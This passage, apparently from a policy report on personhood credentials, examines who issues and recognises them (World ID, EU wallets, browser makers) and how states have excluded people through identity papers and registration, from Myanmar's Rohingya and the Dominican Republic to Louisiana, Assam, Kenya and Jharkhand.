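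| UK digital ID (planned) | The government | Yes, since a change of plan in January 2026 | No, because it identifies the holder |

World ID lets people verify with a selfie, a government ID or a visit to an "Orb", a device that scans their irises. Each service chooses which of these it requires. Only the Orb compares each new person with everyone already enrolled, in a way that AI can't easily fake. Larkin and DiResta cite World's own count of 17,827,388 verified people at the end of 2025, and Axios reported about 17.9 million in April 2026. If the two figures count the same thing, growth had almost stopped. Regulators in several countries have ordered World to stop scanning or delete data.

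World has responded by signing up large companies. In April it announced that its Tinder pilot would expand from Japan to the United States and other markets, and the e-signature company Docusign began testing World ID to confirm that a human had signed. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* describes the Docusign feature as a premium offering, so most signers are unlikely to encounter it for now. Dina's *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (2026) reports that investors paid $52 million for World's tokens in July to fund the expansion. By October, World had a separate World ID app with a far wider reach than the Orbs, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

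The Zoom feature became generally available in October. It compares the signed photo that the Orb took at enrolment with a new selfie and the video that the other participants see, and shows a badge if all three match. The badge confirms that the expected person is on the call. This is useful against deepfakes but has little to do with unlinkable pseudonymity, since the other participants know who that person is.

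World also launched a product for banks that month. It named Bain Capital and VanEck as design partners but did not name any bank using the product (Abrams, 2026, *World launches World ID suite for banks*). Bain Capital's cryptocurrency arm had bought tokens in the July sale, so its support is weak evidence of demand from banks.

**The European Union.** Under the law behind the EU wallets, using one is voluntary, and services may not disadvantage people who decline. But the law also creates demand by requiring some services to accept the wallet from any user who wants to use it. This applies to very large platforms that ask users to log in and, from December 2027, to banks, telecoms firms and other larger companies that must use strong customer authentication. Such guaranteed acceptance would be valuable to any private issuer. The wallet isn't itself a personhood credential, because the state's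 identity record can be linked from one site to another, but Porcelli's tokens show how an issuer could build something close to one on top of it.

The age-verification app is a separate project. In April 2026 the European Commission urged member states to make it available by the end of the year.

In China, rules that took effect in July 2025 let people apply to a state platform for a "network number", a string of letters and digits that replaces their name and ID number when they register with a website. State media reported in May 2025 that more than six million people had signed up. The rules call this voluntary and generally forbid participating sites to demand the underlying identity details. But China has long required users of many online services to register under their real identity, so people who don't use a network number often have to identify themselves another way. The number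 hides a user's identity from the website, but the police ministry can connect the number to the user. Adler and colleagues' definition of a personhood credential requires that the issuer be unable to do this.

In September 2025 the UK government announced a digital ID that people would need by 2029 to prove their right to work. After heavy public opposition, it dropped that requirement in January 2026. Employers will still have to make the checks digitally, but workers will be able to use other documents, such as a passport. The planned ID would contain a name, photo, date of birth and nationality or residence status. Political pressure of this kind doesn't affect a market that has tipped in the same way.

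### Services, lists and phones

Even an issuer with millions of holders depends on others to recognise its credential. The market for age checks suggests that this dependence can give a few large services considerable power.

*Clear Human Web* reports that one provider serves over 60% of the sites that verify ages in US states with mandates. The figure comes from Minocha and colleagues, who found the British company Yoti on 991 of 1,650 sites in Georgia and 994 of 1,602 in Texas. They did not measure how many people Yoti had checked. They also inferred from the sites' code that two companies ran most of the sites. Hammy Media appeared to operate 701 in Georgia and 650 in Texas, and Multi Media appeared to operate another 214 in Georgia and 209 in Texas. Without those two companies' sites, Yoti's share falls to about 10% in Georgia and 18% in Texas.

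So Yoti looks dominant largely because two customers chose it. They could presumably switch to another company, which would hurt Yoti far more than anything it could do to them. The sites attributed to Multi Media already use Yoti alongside two competitors, so a visitor rejected by one may be able to try another. Individual visitors don't have the bargaining power that Yoti's customers have, either with the site or with the company that checks them.

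Governments can make an issuer important in the same way. ID.me reports 157 million users, and Larkin and DiResta count 21 US federal agencies that use it. People who need to use a tax or veterans' service online have a strong reason to enrol, whatever they think of the company. Regulators have similar influence over banks because they decide what evidence of identity a bank may rely on. In August 2026, World Foundation submitted comments on a proposed US rule on how companies that issue stablecoins, a kind of digital currency, must identify their customers.

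A small forum can't investigate every issuer that asks for recognition, so it will probably adopt a list that someone else maintains. Whoever maintains the list can create a market for a new issuer by adding it, or destroy an existing issuer's market by removing it. One option Porcelli leaves open is to let each site keep its own list. That would spread the power most widely in principle, but most sites would likely keep whatever list came with their software.

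Phone and browser makers also have power, because a credential is useless if the phone won't store it or the browser won't present it. Apple devices can already skip some CAPTCHAs by presenting tokens that rely on Apple's attestation of the device. Chrome now supports, by default, a standard way for websites to request credentials from a wallet. An issuer whose format the browser doesn't support would have to persuade people to install extra software. Governments can force these companies to give competitors access. For years Apple kept rival payment apps from using the iPhone's contactless chip, and it agreed to give them access in Europe in July 2024 only after the European Commission brought an antitrust case.

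### Licences to verify

Some issuers also control who may check their credentials. Under EU rules that apply from 24 December 2026, an organisation that wants to request data from a wallet must register in its home country and declare which data it will request. It receives a certificate, which the wallet checks before responding. The national registrar can suspend or cancel the registration, for example if the organisation requests more data than it declared.

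This protects Ines from a fake shop that wants to collect her identity details. It also lets the state act against a service without acting against any of its users. A government that disliked a campaign group's website could look for a fault in the site's registration and use it to cancel the registration, and the site could then no longer verify its members. Porcelli's design reduces this danger for websites because, on Porcelli's reading of the rules, only the token issuer has to register. But if a registrar cancelled the issuer's registration, every site that relied on that issuer would lose its verified visitors as their tokens expired.

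India has run a stricter system for years. Its identity programme, Aadhaar, has issued numbers to more than 1.3 billion people and holds their fingerprints, iris scans and photographs in a central database. To check someone against the database, an organisation needs permission from the agency that runs it, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI). The organisation must also connect through an approved intermediary, and UIDAI can charge for each check. India's Supreme Court restricted private companies' use of Aadhaar in 2018. Rules issued in January 2025 widened access again, but a private company must first submit its proposal to a government ministry or department, which decides whether to forward it to UIDAI.

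In December 2017 UIDAI suspended the phone company Bharti Airtel and its payments bank from using Aadhaar to identify customers. Airtel had used its phone customers' identity checks to open bank accounts for them, often without their informed consent, and government fuel subsidies had ended up in those accounts. The suspension was a reasonable response to this abuse. But the government had also ordered phone companies to re-verify their customers through Aadhaar, so Airtel couldn't follow that order without UIDAI's permission. UIDAI let the phone checks resume within days, under conditions. An agency with that much control over a company could demand other things from it.

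Licensing works only if the issuer or the wallet takes part in the check. If the issuer publishes its list of keys, as the tax office does in the example, anyone can verify Ines's proof and the office can't prevent it. This favours the simpler design, but it also means nobody can stop a dishonest site from asking for proof.

### How browser makers removed certificate authorities

The web has relied on lists of trusted issuers for three decades. When Ines's browser opens the forum, it has to verify that it has reached the real one. A company called a certificate authority checks that the forum controls its web address and signs a certificate confirming this. The browser accepts the certificate only if the authority is on its list, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the lists that matter most. If they remove an authority, it can still sign certificates, but visitors to any site that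 uses one will see a warning.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and created more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them to impersonate Google and spy on about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days of learning about the attack, and it went bankrupt within a month. The Dutch government had relied on DigiNotar for its own websites, so it had to ask foreign software companies for time to keep its services working. Mozilla at first exempted the government's certificates and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands, but only for a short time.

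Symantec was a much larger authority, with more than 30% of valid certificates in 2015 by Google's estimate. In March 2017 Google's engineers accused it of failing to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec called the claims exaggerated and put the number of faulty certificates at 127. Google still had Chrome stop accepting Symantec's old certificates, in stages during 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

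In 2024, Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from that November. It cited years of smaller rule violations and broken promises to improve, rather than any comparable disaster. Certificates issued earlier stayed valid until they expired. Mozilla followed with its own deadline, and Entrust later sold its public certificate business.

In each case the browser makers decided the outcome, although the certificate authority, its paying customers and, with DigiNotar, a national government wanted more time or a different result. Google hardly needed the other browser makers to agree, since few websites would tolerate a warning shown to every visitor using Chrome. If personhood credentials develop the same way, whoever supplies the default list of accepted issuers in browsers and wallets will have more power than most issuers.

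Browser makers have generally used this power to make the web safer, helped by public logs that let outsiders spot certificates an authority should never have signed. A credential list would be harder to police. Google can recognise a false certificate in its name and complain, but a credential for an invented person has no real owner who could do so.

Legislators can also take back part of the decision about which issuers to trust. The EU's wallet law requires browsers to recognise a class of website certificates from issuers that member states have approved. Hundreds of security researchers objected to a draft in 2023, warning that it would stop browsers from removing an issuer that a government wanted to keep. The final version allows browser makers to take precautions when they have evidence of a security problem, but they must notify the authorities, and a national supervisor can ask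 them to withdraw the precautions.

Removing an issuer would also be harder on credential holders than removing a certificate authority was on websites. A site that loses its certificate authority can get a certificate from another, often free and within minutes. If services stopped recognising the tax office's credentials, Ines would have to find another issuer willing to enrol her, and the forum would treat her as a new user unless it had a way to transfer her old account. Google took more than a year to phase out Symantec's certificates because so many sites depended on them. An issuer with a hundred million holders could expect at least as much time, even if it had been signing credentials for people who didn't exist.

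## Rules on who is eligible

The tax office in the example enrols anyone with a tax number, including Ines's flatmate Samir, who moved to the country for work and kept his foreign passport. A minister could restrict eligibility to citizens. Samir's credential would then lapse at the next renewal, along with those of all other foreign residents, without anyone looking at his case. Governments have changed the rules on citizenship and identity papers in much the same way, with far worse consequences than losing a forum account.

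### Statelessness and missing papers

In international law, a stateless person is someone whom no state considers a national under its own law. *Global Trends* (2026), the yearly report of the UN refugee agency (UNHCR), estimates that 4.5 million people were stateless at the end of 2025. It adds that the true number is probably much higher, because official statistics miss many stateless people.

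Far more people have a nationality but can't prove it. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and over half of them are children whose births nobody registered. Most are presumably citizens of the country they live in. Other people, including many registered refugees, have papers but no nationality.

A registration drive can help a citizen without papers, but a stateless person usually needs a change in the law or in how officials apply it. The two problems also make each other worse. Someone who can't show where their parents were born may fail a nationality test even though they meet its requirements, and a government that wants to exclude a group can start by withholding its members' papers.

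### Myanmar's successive cards

The Rohingya, a Muslim minority from western Myanmar, make up 41% of the stateless people in UNHCR's count. *Problems with Facts about Rohingya Statelessness* (Cheesman, 2015) blames their statelessness on what officials did with a 1982 law, and disputes the many accounts that say the law itself stripped them of citizenship.

Under the citizenship act of 1948, people of any ethnicity were citizens if they and their parents were born in the country and their family had been settled there for at least two generations. From 1952 the government issued National Registration Cards, which didn't mention race or religion. The cards were not formally proof of citizenship, but people used them that way.

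Burma's 1982 citizenship law made ancestry the main test. It reserved full citizenship largely for "national races" that had settled in the country before 1823, just before the first war with Britain, and let the government decide which groups counted. The official list later grew to 135 groups but did not include the Rohingya. The law also created two lesser classes, associate and naturalised citizens. General Ne Win, the country's ruler, said the state could not fully trust the people in these classes. Anyone who was already a citizen was supposed to remain one, which should have included most Rohingya.

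Most Muslims in the townships near Bangladesh lost their status when officials replaced identity cards. The exchange began slowly in 1985 and sped up after a new junta took power in 1988. They handed in their old cards and expected new ones, but registration officers kept the old cards and, apparently on orders from above, refused to issue new ones. The law allowed the officers to refuse without giving a reason. They gave out "white cards" instead, which were temporary papers meant for people who had lost a card or were waiting for a decision.

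A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that about 700,000 Rohingya received white cards, which remained their main identity document for about twenty years. In the 1990s the authorities also stopped issuing birth certificates to Rohingya children in northern Rakhine State, so the next generation had even fewer documents to prove their identity.

White card holders could vote in a referendum in 2008 and an election in 2010. In February 2015 parliament confirmed that they could vote in another referendum, but days later the government announced that it would revoke the cards, according to Reuters' *In Rohingya camp, tensions mount over Myanmar plan to revoke ID cards* (2015). About 150,000 Muslims had voted in the township of Buthidaung in 2010. In *Myanmar's Rohingya Muslims Barred from Voting*, Long (2015) expected about a dozen to be able to vote there in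 November 2015.

People who handed in a white card got a paper receipt. According to the newspaper Prothom Alo, the next document offered, the National Verification Card, identified its holder as a non-citizen. In a 2014 pilot of the verification process, Rohingya had to register as "Bengali", which implied that they were foreigners. Many refused because applying meant agreeing with the government's account of who they were. The human rights group BHRN (2019) found that Myanmar had also made participation a condition of return for refugees.

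The mission's next report, to the UN Human Rights Council (2019), found that access to schools, health care and work depended on citizenship, as did land ownership under the constitution. By then more than 743,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh from the army's attacks of August 2017. The mission called the lack of legal status "the cornerstone of the oppressive system", though missing papers didn't cause those attacks.

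### The Dominican Republic's ruling of 2013

For most of the twentieth century, the Dominican constitution gave citizenship to nearly everyone born in the country. One exception was the children of foreigners "in transit", which a 1939 regulation defined as staying up to ten days. Many children of Haitian sugar workers therefore had Dominican birth certificates.

Juliana Deguis, born in 1984 to Haitian parents, was one of them. When she applied for the national identity card, the cédula, officials refused and kept her birth certificate. She sued, and on 23 September 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled against her. It held that foreigners without legal residence had been "in transit", however many years they had stayed. It also ordered the electoral board, which runs the civil register, to search the register back to 1929 for everyone else in her position. A new constitution had already denied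 citizenship to children born to irregular migrants from 2010 onwards. The ruling extended that exclusion to people born up to eighty years earlier. The civic group Participación Ciudadana (2022) describes it as a retroactive and collective revocation.

Estimates of how many people the ruling affected differ widely. Fox News' *Dominican Republic says 24,000 affected by controversial ruling on migrant kids' citizenship* reports that the electoral board first announced 24,392, while human rights groups put the number at about 200,000. By mid-2015 the board's own lists had about 55,000 names. The figures differ partly because they count different people. The board searched its register, so it couldn't find people whose births officials had never recorded. A survey cited by the magazine *America* had found about 210,000 Dominican-born children of Haitian immigrants, not counting grandchildren.

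RFK Human Rights' *Why Dominicans of Haitian descent struggle to have their nationality recognized* explains that a Dominican without a cédula can't vote, hold public office or register a child's birth. After protests at home and abroad, Congress passed Law 169-14 in May 2014, which split those affected into two groups. People whose births were in the register would get their nationality back. People whose births had never been registered could sign up as foreigners and later apply for naturalisation, though they had been born in the country and most had never lived anywhere else. Fewer than 9,000 signed up before the deadline.

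Even in the first group, most of the people RFK Human Rights (2017) interviewed three years later still had no valid documents. The board had moved many of them to a separate register, which made them easy to single out again. Minority Rights Group notes that the board's lists also left out some activists who had lost their nationality in 2013. *Denationalization in the Dominican Republic* argues that the government conceded "just enough to move the case off the front-page news". Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights* reports that people were still struggling to get papers in 2025. In January 2026, the foreign minister denied any plan to soften the ruling, according to DR1 (2026).

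### South Africa's register and pass books

Apartheid South Africa documented nearly everyone and used those records to exclude people. The Population Registration Act of 1950 put the whole population on one register and classified each person by race, based on their appearance and how their community regarded them. This classification determined where people could live, which schools they could attend and whom they could marry.

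A 1952 South African law, officially for the "abolition of passes", replaced older passes with a single reference book. African men over sixteen had to carry it at all times, and by 1963 African women had to as well. The book contained a photograph, a record of employment that the employer had to sign every month, and any permission to be in a town. Africans who had been born in a town or had worked there for many years could stay. Others could stay for only 72 hours without a permit. The sociologist Michael Savage counted more than 17 million arrests and prosecutions under the pass laws between 1916 and 1984.

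In 1970 the government also made every black South African a citizen of a "homeland", a territory it had set aside for one ethnic group, even if they had never been there. Four homelands became nominally independent between 1976 and 1981. No other country recognised them, but South Africa used their independence to cancel the South African citizenship of about eight million people. Parliament abolished the pass laws in 1986 and the racial register in 1991, and those who had lost their citizenship regained it in full in 1994.

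South Africa's pass system harmed people through the papers they held, which put them in a class with fewer rights. This weakens the hope that giving everyone identification would solve the problem of exclusion. A personhood credential could also sort people into classes, even if it listed no attributes. If the tax office kept one list of keys for citizens and another for foreign residents, Samir's proof would show which list his key was on, and a forum could admit only people on the citizens' list.

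### Exclusion by definition

In the Dominican Republic and the South African homelands, the state redefined a category, and everyone in it lost their status at once. This takes the state little effort, and the exclusion is hard to appeal. Deguis could not win by correcting an error about her parents, because the court had changed the legal meaning of the facts about them. An appeals office that only checks whether officials applied the rule correctly could not have helped her.

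Myanmar fits the pattern less neatly, because the new definition did not change existing citizens' status on paper. Officers nonetheless turned away almost a whole population, which they could do because everybody had to give up an old card and apply for a new one. If the old cards had stayed valid, refusing to issue new ones would have done much less damage.

Each time personhood credentials expire, the issuer can exclude people by applying a new eligibility rule at renewal, without revoking anything. For example, a tax office that issues credentials can refuse to renew Samir's under the new rule and publish a list of valid keys that doesn't include one for him. It doesn't need to know which old key was his.

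The comparison has limits. Losing a credential wouldn't expose Samir to arrest or deportation. He and others could also campaign against a published rule, whereas many Rohingya learned of the policy only when an officer refused them. Much depends on who can change the rule. The World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*, an older survey of national identity systems, found that the agency in charge belonged to an interior or home affairs ministry in at least 93 countries. It identified only six where the agency was completely independent.

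### Gaps that a credential inherits

A personhood credential does not require a citizenship test, but an issuer that relies on state documents also adopts the state's rules on who can get them. In the World Bank's older survey, foreigners could register in the national identity system in at least 94 countries, but may not have been able to in many others. At least 90 of 175 countries required a birth certificate from everyone, a rule that would exclude a Rohingya child born after officials stopped issuing them. At least 60 countries had some alternative for people without the usual documents.

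The number of people without official identification fell from slightly more than a billion in 2017 to 850 million in 2021, according to the World Bank. Over half of them are children, and in most regions almost all adults have an ID. In sub-Saharan Africa about 80% of adults have one, and in nine countries fewer than 70% do.

A credential that depends on a digital ID would leave out many more. The World Bank estimates that in 2024, 2.9 billion people had no access to a digital ID they could use for online transactions. Even in the surveyed countries that offer one, only about 32% of adults said they had it. An issuer that also accepted paper documents or passport chips could reach more people, though it would have to check them itself. If the credential were stored on a phone, it would still miss many of the poorest people, since about 41% of adults without an ID say they can't buy a SIM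 card.

UNHCR counted 41.6 million **refugees** at the end of 2025, as well as 9 million people waiting for a decision on an asylum claim. Most have a nationality, but unlike most other people without papers, they may find it dangerous or impossible to ask their own government for a passport. They depend on papers from the host country or from UNHCR, and an issuer would have to decide whether to accept these.

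Accepting refugees needn't weaken the limit of one credential per person. About 1.2 million Rohingya live in Bangladesh as refugees, and UNHCR attributes much of a recent rise in their recorded number to better biometric enrolment, which also registered people who had arrived in earlier years. Fingerprints and iris scans guard against double enrolment better than birth certificates do. An issuer could probably count these refugees more reliably than the citizens of many countries, so a rule that excluded them would be a political choice.

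Each member state provides **the EU wallet** to its own residents, and what happens to groups such as asylum seekers will depend largely on its national registers. People who live outside the EU generally have no wallet. If a Spanish newspaper admitted only visitors with the tokens that Porcelli proposes, a reader in London would be treated the same as an undeclared bot. *Clear Human Web* accepts this as a consequence of using state identity as the root of trust, and expects it to remain even when the technology improves. The newspaper could also accept a British issuer, but then it would have to trust that issuer to count people honestly.

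### Should governments attest that someone is human?

Some designers object to the state's role altogether. In July 2025 Daniel Hardman, who works on digital identity, started a debate about it on a mailing list for people who write credential standards. Hardman (2025) described how an immigration officer in Miami tried to keep the only original identity papers of two children Hardman had adopted from Haiti, and gave the papers back after a heated argument. Without the papers, Hardman wrote, the family could not have proved to any government that the children existed.

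Hardman accepts that governments can certify citizenship and residence, but argues that they should not certify that someone is human. Bureaucracies already cause great suffering when they withhold documents from refugees and migrants, and the stakes would be higher if the missing document were proof of being human. Hardman wants doctors, nurses and tribal elders to be able to attest to this instead. Hardman complains that Adler and colleagues, while allowing for other issuers, mostly assume a government. That is partly fair, since the first example in their paper is a state that grants credentials to people with tax numbers.

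Manu Sporny, who runs the credential company Digital Bazaar and co-wrote that paper, had argued on the list that credentials are useless without issuers people already trust, and that replacing those institutions wholesale seemed unrealistic. Three weeks later Sporny agreed with much of Hardman's case. Sporny thought governments shouldn't be the only source of proof, but expected them to remain a main one for some time. Sporny wanted "many equivalent roots of trust" and admitted that the standards community didn't yet have a compelling way to provide them.

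Hardman then narrowed the claim to allow a government to design and pay for the process, as long as a named person signed the result, as a judge signs an adoption decree. The credential would contain only biometrics and details of how the check was done, with no facts about legal identity. An elder's signature would then be of the same kind as a judge's, and each service could decide which process it trusted. Bouma (2025) went further and asked for a protocol with no privileged issuers, in which the most disadvantaged user would have the same standing as a government.

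Having a named person sign the credential wouldn't change who is eligible, though that person would be easier to hold to account than an office and might refuse an unjust order. Myanmar's registration officers were individuals too, and they appear to have followed instructions. If the government writes the rule and can dismiss the judge, Samir will probably get the same answer from the judge as from the tax office. Putting biometrics inside the credential would also create a new privacy risk if a service saw them.

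A bigger difficulty is that Hardman's argument concerns whether someone is human, while a personhood credential also has to show that they haven't already enrolled. A midwife can confirm from her own knowledge that someone is human, but she can't know whether another midwife enrolled the same person last year under a different name. To find out, all the midwives would need to share a register or a biometric database, and whoever ran it would have much of the power that Hardman wants to take from governments. If each midwife counted as a separate issuer instead, one person could collect a credential from every midwife who would see them.

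### Roots of trust outside the state

The case for non-state roots of trust allows governments to issue credentials too, and requires only that people whom governments leave out have another way to get one. World's Orb compares irises and needs no passport, so a stateless person who can reach one could get the same credential as anyone else. A vouching system could admit a person whom existing members know, whatever their legal status. An aid agency could issue credentials to the refugees it has already registered.

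Each of these has its own eligibility rule, written or not. World operates only where it has Orbs and regulators let it use them. Vouching requires knowing a member, and a displaced family in a new city may know none. Local vouchers can also exploit their position. One father in Rakhine told the UN mission that he had paid a village administrator 15,000 kyat to report his daughter's birth. She never appeared on the household list, and when officials found her missing from it, he had to pay them another 50,000 kyat to avoid prison.

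Data in a non-state register can still reach a state. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that Bangladesh had given the government of Myanmar data on Rohingya refugees, collected jointly with UNHCR, so that Myanmar could assess who might return. Many refugees told the organisation that nobody had asked for their consent. UNHCR replied that staff had asked each family separately, and that refusing did not affect their aid.

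## Enrolment: documents, officials and machines that turn people away

Ines is a citizen with a tax number, so she qualifies under both the old rule and the minister's new one. She could still leave the tax office without a credential if she lacks a required document, the clerk isn't satisfied with her answers, or a scanner fails to recognise her. Such refusals don't change the published rule, so they are harder to notice than the decision about Samir.

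### What Southern registrars did with their discretion

Since 1870 the US Constitution has forbidden states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Southern states that wanted to stop Black men from voting therefore wrote rules that didn't mention race, and relied on local registrars to apply them unequally. Mississippi did this in its 1890 constitution, and most other Southern states copied parts of it over the next two decades.

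A poll tax was a yearly charge, usually a dollar or two, that people had to pay before they could vote. Louisiana required men under sixty to have paid for two earlier years, so a man who first decided to vote in an election year was too late. In Alabama unpaid years added up, and a man who had never paid could owe up to $36. Literacy tests required applicants to read or write. Under an understanding test, the registrar read out a passage of the constitution and decided whether the applicant had explained it properly. Mississippi offered this test to men who couldn't read, which let registrars admit illiterate white men by giving them easy passages.

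Louisiana's 1898 constitution introduced a poll tax, literacy and property requirements, and a complicated registration form, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day May 12, 1898*. An applicant had to fill in the form without help, giving his age in years, months and days, or else own property worth at least $300. About 40% of the state's registered voters couldn't read, so these rules would have shut out many white men too. The "grandfather clause" spared most of them by exempting any man who had been entitled to vote at the start of 1867, as well as his sons and grandsons. Black men in Louisiana could not vote at that time. The legislature then made every voter register again.

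Judge John Minor Wisdom (1963) set out the results in *United States of America v. State of Louisiana*. Louisiana's registers listed 130,344 Black and 164,088 white voters in January 1897. In March 1900 they listed 5,320 Black and 125,437 white voters. By 1910 there were 730 Black voters left, fewer than one in 200 of the state's adult Black men.

Louisiana's 1898 convention had considered an understanding test and rejected it as "based on fraud". The state adopted one anyway in 1921, after the Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's grandfather clause. Registrars hardly used it for thirty years, because the Democratic Party barred Black voters from its primaries and the primaries decided nearly every election. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 1944. By 1956 Black registration had risen from about 1,000 to 161,410, and state officials and segregationist groups were urging registrars to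 use the test.

The registrar chose which passage an applicant had to explain, from a state constitution of 443 sections and a federal one of 56. White applicants tended to get sections they could explain with a stock phrase such as "freedom of speech", and one registrar accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH". Black applicants got sections on taxes and courts. One failed after correctly explaining that a tax on railway stock owned by non-residents could not exceed forty mills on the dollar. Another reported that the registrar had called the answer right, "but it wasn't like she wanted me to say it". Registrars gave most of these tests aloud, so rejected applicants usually had no written record to use in an appeal.

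Some Louisiana parishes (counties) registered no Black voters. According to *United States v. Ward*, a federal case about Madison Parish, 5,181 Black and 3,334 white people of voting age lived there in 1960, and all 2,713 registered voters were white. In neighbouring East Carroll Parish, the registrar required two registered voters to vouch for each new applicant's identity. All the registered voters were white, and Black applicants could find none willing to vouch for them. A personhood credential that relies on vouching by existing holders could exclude a group in the same way if nobody from that group held the credential at the start.

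### Registration rules and violence

White Louisianans had also used force to keep Black people from voting, so it is hard to tell how much the rules themselves reduced voting. Democrats regained power in 1877 through violence, intimidation and fraud, including stuffed ballot boxes and "lost" Republican votes, according to the history magazine 64 Parishes. In 1949 the political scientist V. O. Key suggested that laws like Louisiana's mostly formalized a result that such methods had already achieved. The historian J. Morgan Kousser disputed this in 1974, using election returns to argue that the laws caused a further large fall in voting.

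The timing helps separate the effect of violence from the effect of the rules. In 1888, after two decades of violence, Louisiana still had slightly more Black than white registered voters. When the rules later changed, the number of Black registered voters fell by 96% in about three years. White registration fell by 24% over the same period, which is consistent with the rules also excluding some poor white men.

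Being registered did not necessarily mean being able to vote freely, however. Wisdom notes that in 1896 a governor running on white supremacy won his biggest majorities where Black registration was heaviest, which is hard to explain without fraud or pressure. So the figures are good evidence of how the new rules affected registration, but they overstate how much political influence Black voters still had to lose. Violence and fraud had also put the people who wrote the rules into office.

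*Suppressing Black Votes* (Keele, Cubbison and White, 2021) uses registration records to compare Louisiana parishes where registrars used the understanding test with parishes where they didn't. Where registrars used it, Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points and white registration barely changed. All the parishes had the same law, so the difference came from how officials behaved. Some of the decline happened because officials in the parishes that used the test had struck existing voters off the rolls and made them apply again, and intimidation may also have been worse there. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole local campaign, including the test.

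Comparisons of turnout across states suggest that the poll tax reduced voting the most. It was a small charge with a deadline, so it could exclude people without a hostile official. Literacy tests may mainly have kept out uneducated white men, because other rules had already excluded most Black voters.

### An applicant in Assam

The politics of Assam, a state in north-eastern India, have long centred on migration from neighbouring Bangladesh. Between 2015 and 2019 officials drew up a National Register of Citizens under the Supreme Court's supervision. All 33 million applicants had to prove that they belonged on it.

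Suppose a woman called Rahima, born in an Assamese village in 1975, applied. She had to show that an ancestor had lived in India before midnight on 24 March 1971, just before the war that made Bangladesh independent. She found her father in a 1966 voter list, which counted as proof, as did old land deeds, passports and school certificates.

Rahima then had to prove who her father was. Nobody had registered her birth, she had left school without a certificate, and every voter list that included her identified her as her husband's wife. The secretary of her village council could certify whose daughter she was and where she had moved when she married. Nearly three million married women relied on such certificates. In 2017 the state's high court ruled the certificates worthless, but the Supreme Court restored them later that year, subject to extra checks. Rahima also had to submit a family tree,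 which officials compared with those of everyone else who claimed the same ancestor. If a brother had forgotten to include her in his tree or had spelled a name differently, she could expect to be summoned to a hearing.

The draft register of July 2018 left out about 4 million people, most of whom contested it. The final one, published on 31 August 2019, included 31.1 million people and excluded 1.9 million, according to The Sentinel's *Assam Government Seeks 2 Months From SC to Reply on NRC Identity*. Officials had therefore accepted, on review, more than half of the people they first turned away. Many people who qualified had evidently failed the first time because of their paperwork.

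If Rahima is among the 1.9 million, she can appeal to a Foreigners Tribunal, where she has to prove her case again, but only after she receives a rejection slip with the reasons (Hindustan Times, *Yet to begin issuing rejection slips to 1.9 million*, 2026). She then has 120 days to appeal. More than seven years later, nobody has received a slip. In October 2026 the central government told the Supreme Court that it had not begun to issue them because it had not yet formally notified the register (OrissaPOST, *Centre tells SC rejection slips for 19 lakh excluded from Assam NRC*, 2026). Assam has around 100 tribunals. If everyone appealed, each tribunal would have about 19,000 cases and, at five decisions every working day, would need some fifteen years to decide them.

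People on the register have gained little either. Roy's *NRC Assam* describes a petition complaining that they never received the national identity cards they were due. Other groups think the register includes too many foreigners. The Sentinel's *Supreme Court Admits AASU's Plea for Error-Free NRC, Seeks Response from Centre* reports that in November the Court asked both governments to respond to a student union that wants officials to re-examine the register. Rahima's exclusion could last years more, though no court has ruled against her.

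About 2.7 million people gave fingerprints when they contested the draft register, and the government then blocked them from getting Aadhaar numbers, even if they made it onto the final list. In August 2024 the government announced it would unblock about 935,000 of them.

The tribunals' record in other citizenship cases suggests what Rahima could expect. In July 2026 the Supreme Court called for a "fair, lawful and reasonable" process and ordered new hearings for 27 people whom tribunals had declared foreigners (Pathak, in *Supreme Court Orders Fresh Hearings in 27 Assam Foreigner Cases*). Many had missed their original hearings because of illness, poverty, illiteracy or confusion about the procedure, according to Hindustan Times' *A second chance for 27 Assam residents declared foreigners* (2026). They lost because the burden of proof was on them, although missing a hearing is not evidence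 of where someone was born.

### Extra proof for Kenya's Nubians

Assam officially held everyone to the same standard, but Kenya required more from some groups, including Nubians, who descend mainly from Sudanese soldiers whom the British army brought to East Africa more than a century ago. Most Kenyans could get a national identity card at eighteen by showing a birth certificate and a parent's card. Young Nubians also had to appear before a vetting committee of officials and elders, which met only from time to time and might ask for a grandparent's papers. Without the card they couldn't vote, open a bank account or take a formal job.

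The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which hears complaints against African governments, ruled in 2015 that this treatment was discriminatory and told Kenya to use objective criteria. The committees continued for another decade. In February 2025 President William Ruto announced an end to special vetting, and the government issued new registration guidelines that spring. The change drew a legal challenge. Because it rests on an executive decision, and the registration act still lets an officer ask any applicant for further evidence, a later government could bring back extra checks for Nubians without parliament's approval.

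### The Jharkhand experiment

India sells subsidised grain to poor households through local shops, but some of it never reaches them. In 2016 the state of Jharkhand began to require an Aadhaar fingerprint check at each purchase. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, worked with the state to randomly assign 87 of 132 sub-districts to get the fingerprint machines early and the other 45 to get them later. About 15 million people in these sub-districts were entitled to grain, and the researchers followed a sample of roughly 3,800 households. They measured leakage as the difference between the grain the state sent out and the grain households received.

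The fingerprint check alone didn't reduce leakage, because a shopkeeper could still scan a customer's finger and then hand over less than the full ration. The average household received about as much as before, though collecting it took about 17% more in time and money. But the value of rations received fell by about 10% for the 23% of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the experiment began.

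In July 2017 the state started using the machines' records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, and cut its deliveries by that amount. Leakage fell sharply, but some shopkeepers no longer had the calculated amount and passed part of the shortage on to their customers. In the areas that had received the machines first, genuine recipients bore roughly a quarter of the cut. The state dropped the policy after a few months of protest. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million genuine recipients lost access to their rations at some point during the reforms.

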